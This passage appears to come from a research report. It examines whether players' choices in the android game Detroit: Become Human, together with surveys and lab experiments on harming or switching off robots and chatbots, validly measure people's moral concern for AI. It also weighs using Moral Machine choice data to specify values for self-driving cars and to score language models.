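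Dreksler and colleagues' results suggest that wording explains much of the remaining difference. The median respondent in their American sample gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, so at least half gave a 75% chance or more that it eventually will. Those people would presumably say yes if asked whether machines could develop consciousness. A clear majority of the sample might therefore have given Chloe the same answer as the players did, even though only 41% of the AIMS respondents from Prolific said that sentient AI was possible.

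Pauketat and colleagues put the same AIMS questions to their main sample and to 1,510 adults from Prolific, which gives a direct estimate of how much the choice of respondents affects the answers. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 66% in the main sample and 57% on Prolific, a difference of nine points. Dreksler and colleagues also used Prolific, about six months earlier, and found 31% support for a government ban on AI with subjective experience, 26 points below the AIMS Prolific figure.

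Part of this second difference comes from how the researchers counted responses. The AIMS figure excludes people with no opinion, while Dreksler and colleagues' figure includes the 28% who neither agreed nor disagreed or didn't know. Among their respondents who took a side, 43% supported a ban, which still leaves a gap of 14 points. Definitions may explain some of that gap. The AIMS question was about sentience, while Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience broadly enough to include seeing or hearing. People may object more to building an AI that can suffer than one that can only see.

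Players probably differ from the public by more than Prolific users do, so selection could affect the results of Chloe's survey by more than the nine points. The direction of that effect is hard to predict. In AIMS, people with more exposure to AI tended to show more moral concern for it, consistent with other research on familiarity. Yet the Prolific sample showed less moral concern than the main sample, despite having far more exposure (64% had talked with a robot or AI, against 29%). The demographic differences that Pauketat and colleagues examined, including exposure, explained only about 4% of that gap. An analyst who relied on players' familiarity with AI could therefore guess wrongly whether they care more or less than the public does, and reweighting by familiarity might not help.

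The gap between freeing Chloe and supporting legal rights is even harder to split into differences between the groups and differences between the questions. Players were deciding about one character they had spent hours with, and refusing would have erased her memory. A law would apply to every sentient AI and might cost people money or reduce their control over machines. Someone could consistently free Chloe and oppose the law, so this gap could arise even if players and the public had identical views.

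A short survey could show whether the gap between players' answers and AIMS comes from the questions or from the players. Researchers could put Chloe's question on consciousness, with the same three answer choices, to a random sample of adults in one country and compare their answers with those of players from that country in the same month. If 70% of both groups said yes, the gap would come from the questions. If 45% of the public and 70% of players said yes, it would have to come from who plays or from how playing affects them. Asking people when they buy the game, before they start it, would then distinguish those two explanations.

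### How far to trust the surveys

Opinion surveys are an imperfect standard for judging game data. The main AIMS sample was balanced to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, but it consisted of volunteers from commercial online panels. It did not use the postal recruitment that made the small vaccine survey accurate. The researchers reasonably call it more representative than Prolific, but its remaining error on questions about sentience is unknown.

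Many people may also have no settled opinion to report. In the main AIMS sample, 40% were not sure whether sentient AI was possible, and 48% reported none of the listed experiences with robots or AIs, which included having a conversation with one. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who have thought little about the subject may give unstable answers. When a survey requires a number between 0 and 100, even respondents with no opinion will give one, and the average can be mistaken for public opinion when it mostly reflects first reactions. A player who has spent ten hours on a game about androids may have a firmer view, though the story has helped to form it.

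Small changes in wording can reverse which answer is more common. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, but 31% agreed and 41% disagreed that governments should ban it. These answers are compatible, since someone can think that developers should refrain but that governments should not force them to. But a newspaper could cite the first result to report that Americans oppose conscious AI, or the second to report that they oppose banning it.

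The surveys can also share errors with the game. Neither players nor survey respondents have to give up anything substantial for a machine, so both may seem kinder than they would be if protecting it required a real sacrifice. Both methods often present sentience as established, although nobody knows whether real AI systems are sentient. Films may also influence people's answers to both pollsters and Chloe. Two measures with a common bias can agree even when both are wrong, which is why Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to compare methods that differ as much as possible. Game choices and survey questions differ in vividness, but both are hypothetical.

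### What agreement there is

Establishing convergent validity normally requires two measures taken from the same people, and no available data link individual players' choices in *Detroit* to their answers in a public survey. Even if the totals match, they do not show whether the same people gave both answers, so the comparison can at most support claims about groups.

At that level there is some agreement. Most players think that machines could become conscious, and the probabilities Dreksler and colleagues collected suggest that many Americans would say the same. Most players let Chloe go, and most AIMS respondents think a sentient AI deserves respect. The kindness also has similar limits. Some players freed Chloe and then asked for another android to replace her, much as survey respondents want sentient AIs to have respect and remain subservient. This is perhaps the most interesting parallel,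 because a shared tendency to give the nice answer would not produce these limits. But the studio never published how many players asked for a replacement, so the parallel rests on an anecdote.

The agreement between players' answers and surveys is weak evidence of convergent validity, and only for the claim that people tend to favour treating a machine decently once they accept that it can feel. It does not validate any percentage from the game as an estimate of public opinion. It also doesn't support claims about chatbots, since neither Chloe's first ten questions nor the choice to free her concerns an existing system. Researchers could get stronger evidence by recording players' choices and giving the same players the AIMS questions. If players who spared androids also scored higher on moral concern for AI, and the link remained after accounting for how they treated the game's human characters,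 the choices would measure something more specific than a general tendency to be merciful.

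## Whether choices predict how people treat AI

Players who spare androids might also score highly on a survey of moral concern for AI, and still be no kinder than anyone else to a real chatbot or robot. Their choices would then have no predictive validity for how people treat AI.

### Predicting one person and predicting a population

Hypothetical choices can help predict how individuals will act even if they misestimate the rate for the group, and they can also match the group's rate without predicting individual behavior. Suppose that 100 people play a game in which they can spare an android, and later get a chance to mistreat a chatbot. If 50 spare the android and 50 refrain from mistreating the chatbot, the game's percentage is right. But if only 25 people do both, players who spare the android are no more likely to refrain than players who don't, so knowing a player's choice doesn't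 help predict how she will treat the chatbot.

Now suppose that 90 of 100 players spared the android, and that the 50 who later refrain from mistreating the chatbot are all among them. The game overestimates the share who refrain by 40 percentage points, but the choice is still informative about individuals. All ten players who shot the android mistreat the chatbot, while 56% of those who spared it refrain. The correlation between the two choices is 0.33, the highest possible with these percentages. A scene in which almost everyone is merciful can identify a few unkind players but can't distinguish among the rest.

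A company has to predict individual behavior to know which customers will abuse its robots, but a government can estimate how many people would obey a law against such abuse by predicting only the overall share.

### How unreliable measures weaken a correlation

Even a strong link between mercy in a game and conduct toward AI could look weak, because a single choice is a poor measure of a person. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them, rather than from mood, distraction and chance. It limits the correlation that researchers can observe:

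observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The formula applies when chance errors in one measure are unrelated to errors in the other and to people's true scores. Such errors don't change the covariance of the two measures, but they increase the variance of each. If a measure's reliability is 0.3, lasting differences between people make up 30% of its variance, so its standard deviation is 1/√0.3 times what it would be without errors. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the errors in that measure multiply the correlation by √0.3.

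Suppose the true correlation between concern for androids in a game and concern for AI on a survey scale is 0.6. If a single choice has a reliability of 0.3 and the scale 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.29. The choice would account for about 9% of the variance in survey scores, although the underlying attitudes share 36%. If the outcome were also a single act with a reliability of 0.3, the correlation would fall to 0.18. The experiments with mice and electric shocks had this problem, since each participant made only one or two real decisions.

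Combining several choices gives a more reliable measure than using one. Ten choices that each have a reliability of 0.3 and measure the same thing have a combined reliability of (10 × 0.3)/(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.81, which would raise the correlation with the survey scale from 0.29 to 0.48. But combining them requires records of each player's choices, which *Detroit: Become Human*'s world statistics lack.

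A correlation may be weak because the measures are unreliable or because the true correlation is weak, so researchers have to estimate reliability separately. Having people replay a scene is a bad way to estimate the reliability of game choices, since many of Lagrange's respondents deliberately reversed their choices to see another branch. Comparing similar scenes within one playthrough would work better.

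When players choose between two options, chance errors pull the percentages towards 50%, however many people play. If 80% of players want to spare an android and one player in ten presses the wrong button, the game records 74%.

### Harming a chatbot for money

*Moral Concern for AI* introduces the AI Harm Game, which measures how people treat an existing AI system when they can earn a small bonus by harming it. In the experiment, 498 people in the United States played the game with GPT-4o and chose whether to harm it in each of three rounds. The AI vividly simulated suffering if the participant harmed it and expressed gratitude if the participant refrained.

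Participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, but on average they harmed GPT-4o in only 1.4 of the three rounds, giving up the bonus slightly more than half the time. This average does not show how many people refrained in every round. It would be the same if 47% of participants always took the bonus and the rest never did, or if nearly everyone took it once or twice.

The researchers conclude that many people hesitate to harm responsive AIs even without attributing consciousness to them. A sceptic can also have a moral reason to refrain. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI suffers, and who would pay a dollar to prevent such suffering if it were real, should turn down any bonus below five cents for harming it. People who turn down a small bonus may therefore still strongly doubt that machines have feelings. Offering a larger bonus would show how much money they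 would give up to avoid harming the AI.

Participants may also have shown restraint for reasons unrelated to concern for the AI. They may have disliked reading about agony, just as people may pay to avoid watching a horror film they know is fiction, or they may have wanted to look kind to the researchers. The news site PsyPost describes a cooperation experiment in which participants recognised that bots had no desire for money but shared with them anyway, possibly to show other humans that they could be trusted.

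The abstract for the AI Harm Game mentions no control condition. Three changes to the game would help separate the motives.

| Version of the game | Person concerned for the AI | Person who dislikes the text | Person who wants to look kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |
| The AI writes its reaction, but the participant never sees it | Refrains | Takes the bonus | Refrains |
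| The bonus comes with an equally grim text in which nobody is harmed | Takes the bonus | Refrains | Takes the bonus |
| The computer reverses some choices at random, so nobody can tell what a participant chose | Refrains | Refrains | Takes the bonus |

If participants showed almost no restraint when the AI's reaction was hidden, most of the restraint they showed when it was visible must have come from a dislike of reading it. The last version would not affect participants who want to see themselves as kind, and it may be impossible to separate that motive from concern for the AI.

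Differences between participants are the best evidence that the game measures something moral. People who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI, while women and older people were more reluctant. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this kind of group comparison. But selfish people may want the bonus more, and people low in psychopathy may find descriptions of pain harder to read, so the pattern fits more than one of the explanations.

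Willingness to harm the AI also declined in later rounds. People may have pitied it because of its simulated suffering, or they may have harmed it once out of curiosity and then lost interest. If the second explanation is right, first-round results overstate how many people are willing to harm an AI. In *Detroit*, by contrast, curiosity mostly affects later playthroughs.

People are also kind to AI when nothing unpleasant would happen if they weren't. Imperial College London's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes an online ball-tossing game in which participants tried to include an AI player that they felt was being left out, although they knew it was virtual. The effect was stronger among older participants, who were also more reluctant in the AI Harm Game. But throwing a ball to a different player requires no sacrifice, so the result is better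 evidence of a social habit than of a willingness to make sacrifices.

### Switching off and damaging robots

In a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, participants played a board game with a robot called iCat. A voice on an intercom then told them to switch it off, which would erase its memory and personality forever, and the robot begged them not to. According to IEEE Spectrum, people hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. All of them eventually switched it off. Researchers might therefore conclude that the robot's character mattered a lot if they measured hesitation, but that it made no difference if they recorded only decisions.

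Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, let participants choose whether to switch off a robot. At the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For a randomly chosen half, the robot cried out that it was scared it would not "brighten up again".

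Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. These 14 people could give several reasons for their choice. Eight said they felt sorry for the robot, and six did not want to act against its will. Some reasons were less moral. Three people said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would continue the conversation, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

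People liked the robot more when it had been friendlier beforehand, but its friendliness made no significant difference to how many of them left it on. If this holds in larger samples, how much someone likes a machine is a poor predictor of whether they will spare it. That would weaken the case for using game choices as predictors, because players' choices depend heavily on which characters they like.

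Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, ran a similar experiment with 106 students in Hungary. The experimenter had instructed participants to turn Nao off at the end of the task. When they were about to do so, it said that it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five participants (33%) left it on, almost the same share as in Germany, even though this meant disobeying an instruction. But the robot pleaded with every participant, so the result cannot confirm that the plea makes the difference. There seems to be no exact replication of the German experiment, and its figure of 30% comes from 43 people, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

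The Hungarian experiment is also one of the closest tests of whether attitudes predict how people treat a robot, because participants answered a questionnaire about robots before they met one. Őrsi and colleagues expected people with more negative attitudes to be more likely to turn the robot off. Their planned comparison found no significant difference (*p* = 0.388). They then tried several statistical models with other predictors. In the best-fitting model, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of turning the robot off by 1.67 (*p* = 0.033).

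Őrsi and colleagues conclude that positive attitudes lead people to heed a robot's request, and *It was Tragic* (2025), a later study of reactions to a robot's shutdown, repeats this conclusion. The evidence is weak. Trying several models raises the odds that one shows a link by chance, so the planned comparison deserves more weight.

But the planned comparison could easily have missed a link. The scale for negative attitudes had a reliability of only 0.51, which rose to just above 0.6 when the researchers dropped an item. If a single decision about a robot has a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.25, which an experiment with 106 people would detect roughly three times in four. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.13 and be detected only about one time in four. The scale also measures fear and dislike of robots, and someone who fears robots can still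 think it wrong to hurt one.

Some participants may have left the robot on because they were nervous. In the best-fitting model, people who felt tense about its request or uncomfortable during the task were more likely to do as it asked. A choice that looks like mercy could therefore come from someone who was unsure what to do and chose what seemed safest.

Experiments in which people are told to harm robots show even more clearly that an act can misrepresent an attitude, because they mainly measure obedience. Horstmann and colleagues describe one in which researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. All participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment, where a person pretended to be shocked. Yet the participants felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. In another experiment,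 everyone obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did it. They may have laughed from enjoyment or from stress, as Milgram's participants did.

Reluctance is just as ambiguous. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, most participants stood up to strike a robot called Pepper when asked, but said they did not want to. Thirty mentioned a general dislike of destroying property, and 19 thought it would be wasteful to damage such an expensive machine. Others felt a connection with Pepper or thought that hitting it would be unjust. A researcher who counted every reluctant participant as morally concerned for the robot would include people who would feel the same about an ordinary appliance.

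People may also behave better in a laboratory than elsewhere. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes a Nao robot that offered people free gifts in public. Twenty-one people stole cookies from it, and eight repeatedly pressed its power button. Nobody mistreated a human who played the same role. When the robot told people not to touch it, two quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more until the experimenters stepped in. In Germany and Hungary, a plea had stopped about a third of participants. The situations differ in many ways, and the people who harass a robot may be a small minority of those who pass it. Still, forecasts of how people will treat robots in shops and streets should be tested there.

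### Two methods that passed an outside test

Researchers in other fields have checked hypothetical choices and games against real behaviour. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, compares survey answers with real votes in Switzerland, where some towns used to decide by secret ballot which immigrants would become citizens. Voters received leaflets describing each applicant, and the results show how much features such as country of origin affected the vote. The researchers later asked people in a survey to judge invented applicants with the same kinds of features.

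The best survey format showed two applicants side by side. On average, its estimates of how much each feature mattered were within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. This is encouraging for Ladak and colleagues' experiment, in which people compared pairs of artificial beings, because it suggests that such comparisons can reveal which features affect a real decision. But a secret ballot leaves no record of how an individual voted, so Hainmueller and colleagues compared groups of people. Their result does not show that a person's survey answers predict her own vote.

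Sea Hero Quest comes closer to *Detroit*, because it is a game and researchers have tested it on individuals. Players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of buoys from memory. Its makers hoped it could help diagnose Alzheimer's disease early, since getting lost is one of the first symptoms. In *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding* (Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019), young adults played several levels on a tablet and then had to find their way to a series of doors in unfamiliar streets. People who took longer routes in the game also tended to walk further in the street, with a correlation of 0.46 among 23 people in London and 0.57 among 26 in Paris.

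Coutrot and colleagues also checked that the game was not just measuring skill at video games. In the training level, the goal is visible from the start, so players only need to know how to steer. Performance on that level had almost no correlation with navigation in the street (0.06), while on the hardest level the correlation was 0.44. An android scene in which nearly every player is merciful may resemble the training level, because it shows that players can follow the story but very little about how they differ.

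A game that predicts one thing may fail to predict something similar. In another Sea Hero Quest task, players travel along a winding river and then shoot a flare back towards the start. In Paris, scores on this task were not significantly related to how accurately people could point back to their starting place in the street. This may be because the game recorded only three possible scores for each attempt. A choice between sparing and shooting an android has only two possible outcomes.

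The results also depend on who plays. In *Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults*, Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025) repeated the London test with 20 people aged 54 to 74. Only one of the four levels they analysed predicted navigation in the street, and even this link is uncertain (correlation 0.41, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.75). The hardest level was too hard, since only one person completed it before the game displayed an arrow to help. If even a navigation game needs a new check for each age group, a finding that android games predict young players' conduct would not automatically apply to older players.

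Researchers could check both methods against records of the behaviour they were meant to predict, because towns had counted the votes and a GPS device recorded how far people walked. Voters have rarely, if ever, decided how to treat an AI system, and there is no objective standard, like the shortest route between two places, for scoring how well a person treats a chatbot. Researchers can record insults and test whether game choices predict them, but they cannot test whether the chatbot was owed better treatment.

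### A study that would test the link directly

No published study appears to have followed the same people from their choices in a game to their later attitudes or conduct toward AI. Boch's studies measured attitudes soon after people played *Detroit*, and the Hungarian experiment compared attitudes with conduct but involved no game. A direct test would need to combine the two approaches, and it could use existing methods.

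Researchers could randomly assign 500 adults to play a story game about androids and 200 to play an unrelated game of the same length. They would recruit all 700 in one country from a random list of addresses, leave out anyone who has already played the android game, and lend equipment to those who need it. If 350 of the 500 completed the study, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

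All participants would answer questions about AI a month before playing. They would also report characteristics that could create a misleading link between their choices in the game and how they treat AI. For example, the Sentience Institute found that identifying as a science fiction fan was among the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AI. Fans may both spare androids and treat chatbots well, so the researchers would have to test whether the choices still predict how people treat chatbots after accounting for fandom.

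The game would have ten scenes in which players can spare or harm an android, and ten similar scenes with human characters. Sparing the character would lead to extra story content in half of each set and to less content in the other half. Only first choices would count. After the last scene, players would say whether they had believed the androids could suffer.

The researchers would measure the outcomes three months later, because the story could still be influencing people after a shorter delay. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgements were still changed about two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot, although only 47 people completed the study. Three months may also be too short, but comparing the two groups of players would show whether the android game still influenced people.

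**Outcomes.** A separate research team would invite participants to what seemed to be a new study, so that they would not try to match their earlier choices. Participants would answer the questions about AI again and choose from a list the beings they feel morally obliged to show concern for, a measure described in the Sentience Institute's *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*. They would then play ten rounds of the AI Harm Game, some with the AI's reaction hidden. After that, they would use an error-prone chatbot at home for a week, and the researchers would count their insults. Participants would consent to the recording beforehand and learn its purpose afterwards.

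The study should include outcomes that require small sacrifices and outcomes that require large ones. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites theoretical reasons to expect intentions to match behaviour more closely when little is at risk. Game choices might therefore predict who is polite to a chatbot but not who would give up twenty dollars for one.

The strongest support would be a correlation of at least 0.2 between sparing androids and not harming the AI when its reaction is hidden. Most of that correlation would have to remain after the researchers controlled for fandom, mercy towards human characters and earlier survey answers. If it disappeared once they controlled for the survey answers, the choices might be a valid measure, but a five-minute questionnaire would predict how people treat the AI just as well.

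A correlation of zero among 350 people would be evidence against the choices predicting how people treat AI. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.10. If the ten choices had a reliability of 0.8 and the outcome 0.6, the researchers could rule out a true correlation above about 0.15, so poor measurement would not be a good explanation for the lack of a link.

The same data could help test how well the game predicts a population's behavior, but the test would need a second round in another country. Suppose players spare androids 80% of the time and refrain from harming the AI 55% of the time. The researchers could run the game in the second country, subtract 25 points from the percentage who spare androids, and publish the result as a forecast before measuring how people there treat the AI. If the gap were about 25 points there too, a corrected percentage from the game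 would be a useful forecast. If it were 5 points in one country and 40 in another, no single correction would work.

Even if game choices don't predict how people treat today's chatbots, they might predict how people will treat more advanced machines. The Sentience Institute also found that people attribute more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones, and *Detroit* is set in 2038. Players who spare its androids may be expressing a view about machines that don't exist yet. To test whether players' choices predict how they treat later AI systems, researchers would have to follow the participants and repeat the outcome measures as those systems change.

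## Using choice data in AI policy and value specification

Some researchers have turned recorded choices directly into instructions for machines, without first testing whether the choices predict behavior. This is one approach to value specification, which means deciding and stating what an AI system should aim for, weigh and avoid. Nearly all of this work concerns self-driving cars, so it covers how machines should treat people. But the same method could turn players' choices about androids into rules for how to treat AI systems.

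### A vote by 1.3 million people

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system from an early part of the Moral Machine data, which contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. They propose that a machine can follow society's combined opinions, because ethicists have long disagreed about the right principles.

The first step is to collect choices between pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers that encode details such as how many girls or dogs it affects and whether they are passengers or pedestrians.

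The second step fits a model to each voter's choices. The model assumes that a voter gives each feature a fixed weight and adds the weights up, with some random variation between decisions. If β is the list of her weights, and *x* and *z* are two outcomes, then:

P(she prefers *x* to *z*) = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*))

β·(*x* − *z*) is the total value of *x* minus the total value of *z*, and Φ converts this difference into a probability using the normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. A computer searches for the weights that make the voter's choices most probable.

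The third step averages the weights of all voters, because a car cannot run 1.3 million models in a split second. In the last step, the car adds up the average weights for each option and takes the one with the highest total.

In an invented example, three voters decide whether a car should spare one child or two elderly people.

| Voter | Weight of a child | Weight of an elderly person | Value of sparing the child | Value of sparing the two elderly people | Probability of choosing the child |
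|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 18% |
| Average weights | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 41% |

The car spares the elderly people, although two of the three voters lean towards the child. Carla wins because her choices are more predictable, and the model treats more predictable choices as stronger preferences. Counting strength of preference may be reasonable, but it is not what most people understand by a vote.

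Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest total would win, or tie for first, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. If option *a* has a higher total than *b*, then in the model every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule that elected *b* but not *a* would therefore have to favour one option over the other or penalise *a* for its support. This means the designers don't have to choose between the common voting rules. But the theorem applies to the single averaged model. Real voters may belong to opposing camps, and different voting rules can then produce different winners.

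Averaging can also give minorities too little influence, a concern raised in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose that only two features matter, that 70% of voters care only about the first and 30% only about the second, and that dilemmas vary evenly in every direction. The average weights are then 0.7 and 0.3, and the minority gets its way in about 26% of the dilemmas where the groups disagree. If the minority's weights were instead −0.87 and 0.5, so that it also wanted roughly the opposite of the majority on the first feature, it would get its way in only about 13% of them.

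The system's reported accuracy, 98.2% with two options and 95.1% with ten, is how often the averaged model picks the same winner as a vote among the individual models. It therefore measures only the error added by averaging, and the individual models may also be wrong. In a simulation with voters whose true weights were known, models fitted to 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4%. Moral Machine users made only about 14 choices each, and many different sets of 23 weights fit 14 choices equally well.

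One remedy for having few choices from each person is to assume that people in the same group have similar values, so that everyone's choices help to estimate each person's weights. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) takes this approach, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that it improves predictions. The approach does not correct for an unrepresentative sample.

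Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledge that users may be hasty or poorly informed, that sex and profession perhaps should not affect the decision, and that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They would let a car use the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

### Goal functions for cars

More recently, Gros, Kester and colleagues tried to replace features such as sex and profession with moral considerations. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025) defines an ethical goal function as a formula that scores each possible outcome, so that a car can simulate its options and choose the best one. They considered six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, responsibility for the danger, legality, environmental harm and "fair innings",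 meaning whether a person has had the chance to live a full life.

Each of 89 Dutch university students received 24 scenarios, with two possible actions and a status quo option. The researchers then estimated one set of weights for the whole group with a multinomial logit model:

P(option *i*) = e^(V*ᵢ*) / Σ e^(V*ⱼ*)

V is an option's score, which is the sum of each attribute's level times its weight. The Σ covers all the options. The researchers fitted the weights to four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, five times over. The model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly.

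Random guesses among the three options would be right a third of the time, or about half the time if hardly anyone chose the status quo and the guesses left it out. The model is clearly better than that, but it would still get more than one choice in three wrong. These errors may reflect disagreement among the students rather than wrong weights. If the students split 64 to 36 in every scenario, no single set of weights could predict more than 64% of their choices, because a formula that gives one answer for everybody has to go against some of them.

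The design also limits how the weights can be used. No scenario set a death or serious injury against a minor injury, because the researchers expected students to avoid the serious harm whatever else was at stake. The data therefore cannot show how much illegality or environmental damage would justify a greater risk of death, a trade-off a real car might have to make. Gros and colleagues say the function needs checking against real behaviour or realistic simulations, and they propose to keep revising it with public input.

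Their earlier experiments included damage to the car, but they did not keep this attribute. The goal function gives the car's own welfare no weight because nobody asked about it. This is harmless for today's cars. But if designers fitted a goal function for an AI system that might have interests, leaving those interests out would settle the question of its moral status without any discussion.

### Scoring language models against people

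Researchers also use the Moral Machine to judge AI systems that already exist. For *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto put thousands of its dilemmas, in text form, to 52 language models. They calculated the nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for each model, and measured how far these were from the human ones:

distance = √Σ(AMCE of the model − AMCE of people)²

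Larger open models tended to match people more closely, while updates to a model sometimes improved the match and sometimes worsened it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but anyone who repeats the test with newer models will face the same problems of interpretation.

One problem is that the distance compares a single model with an average over many people. The GPT-4 models had AMCEs above 0.9 for saving more lives, against about 0.6 for people, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe as a substantially stronger preference. Suppose 80 of 100 people always save the larger group and 20 always save the smaller one. Their joint AMCE is 0.6, although each person's own AMCE is either 1 or −1. A model that always saves more lives agrees with 80 of these people on every dilemma, but the formula counts its choices as a deviation from human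 values.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises the more basic objection that such benchmarks use survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Comparing a model's answers with those of the Moral Machine's users can show whether the model reproduces their answers, but not whether it should. At least one government has decided that machines should not reproduce them.

### Why governments might use the data, and why Germany departed from it

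The best reason to consult people's choices is that rules need public acceptance. Awad and colleagues point out that a correct rule for self-driving cars would be useless if people disliked it enough to refuse to use the cars. If the cars were much safer than human drivers, that refusal could lead to far more deaths than the rare dilemmas the rule was for. A law to protect AI systems would have a similar problem if most owners thought it absurd and ignored it.

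Experts are also unrepresentative. AI researchers and professional ethicists are few and highly educated, and many AI researchers work for companies with a financial interest in the answer. They know more than other people about how the systems work, but this gives them no special authority over how much a society should give up to protect those systems. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite the hope that combining many people's moral views cancels out individual mistakes. Averaging does this when the mistakes differ from person to person, but it does not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

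Choice data can also reveal disagreement that a committee might overlook. The Moral Machine's three clusters of countries suggest where a single international rule on age would meet resistance. Averaging everyone's weights loses this information, but designers could publish the spread alongside the average.

"The Moral Machine experiment" (Awad et al., 2018) argues that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of ethical policy. It compares the preferences of the Moral Machine site's users with the rules that a German government ethics commission issued for automated driving in 2017. One rule puts human life ahead of animals, as the users did. Another forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex, but allows that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

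This second rule conflicts with the users' strong preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues warn that a government with such a rule has to explain it and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to spare an older person, but they do not conclude that Germany should change its rule. Germany added the rule to its road traffic law in 2021.

The commission's rule also shows why closeness to human choices is a flawed measure of ethical quality. Suppose a language model matches the public on everything except that it ignores sex, age, fitness and social status, as the rule requires. With the rounded human AMCEs of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for these features, its distance from the public would be √(0.01 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.09) ≈ 0.62. Suppose a second model matches the public on everything, including these four features, except that it has stronger preferences for humans over pets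 and for more lives over fewer, with AMCEs of 0.9 instead of 0.6 for each. Its distance would be about 0.42, so the benchmark would rank it above the first model even though it breaks German law.

A government that overrides public preferences can still use measurements of them to see which parts of a rule will need the most explanation. How much those preferences conflict with the rule depends on the survey question, though, since many people favour ignoring personal features when given that option.

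### Harris's objection

In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the philosopher John Harris accuses Awad and colleagues of treating public agreement as a moral licence to program cars to kill some people and spare others. If most people in a town would let a car run over homeless people to save executives, their agreement would not make that right.

This criticism is overstated when applied to Awad and colleagues, who say that policymakers need not follow the public. It applies better to the voting-based system, which three of the same researchers helped to build and is meant to work without any agreed principles. Its defenders can answer that democracies also settle moral disputes by voting. They can say that a vote makes a law legitimate, in the sense that people who disagree have a reason to accept it until they can change it, even though nobody thinks a vote makes the law morally right. On this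 view, programming a car to follow public preferences needs no more justification than setting a speed limit.

But a vote confers legitimacy only if voters know that they are voting and on what, the electorate consists of the people the law will bind, courts protect basic rights against the majority, and a later vote can repeal the result. The Moral Machine met none of these conditions. Its users were trying out a website, and a user in Brazil would help decide what a car does in Munich. The democratic reply therefore justifies holding a proper vote on the rules, but not treating the clicks as one. Game choices are even less like votes on AI moral status, because a player who spares an android in *Detroit: Become Human* has even less reason to think that she is voting.

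### Quick choices and considered judgments

Another objection is that clicks record first reactions, while an AI's values should follow what people think after reflection. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that users may not spend enough time on the dilemmas but believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out. Averaging over a million people does cancel most random errors, but haste can also bias everyone in the same direction, and averaging would preserve that bias. One example is the Moral Machine users' bias towards high-status characters, which mostly disappeared on the sliders.

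The same researchers give a better example, a Pittsburgh charity called 412 Food Rescue, which has to decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. Some of their colleagues fitted models to the choices of a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 pairwise comparisons. The models predicted the participants' choices about 90% of the time. The participants understood the problem and would be affected by the result, so the pairwise format is compatible with careful thought.

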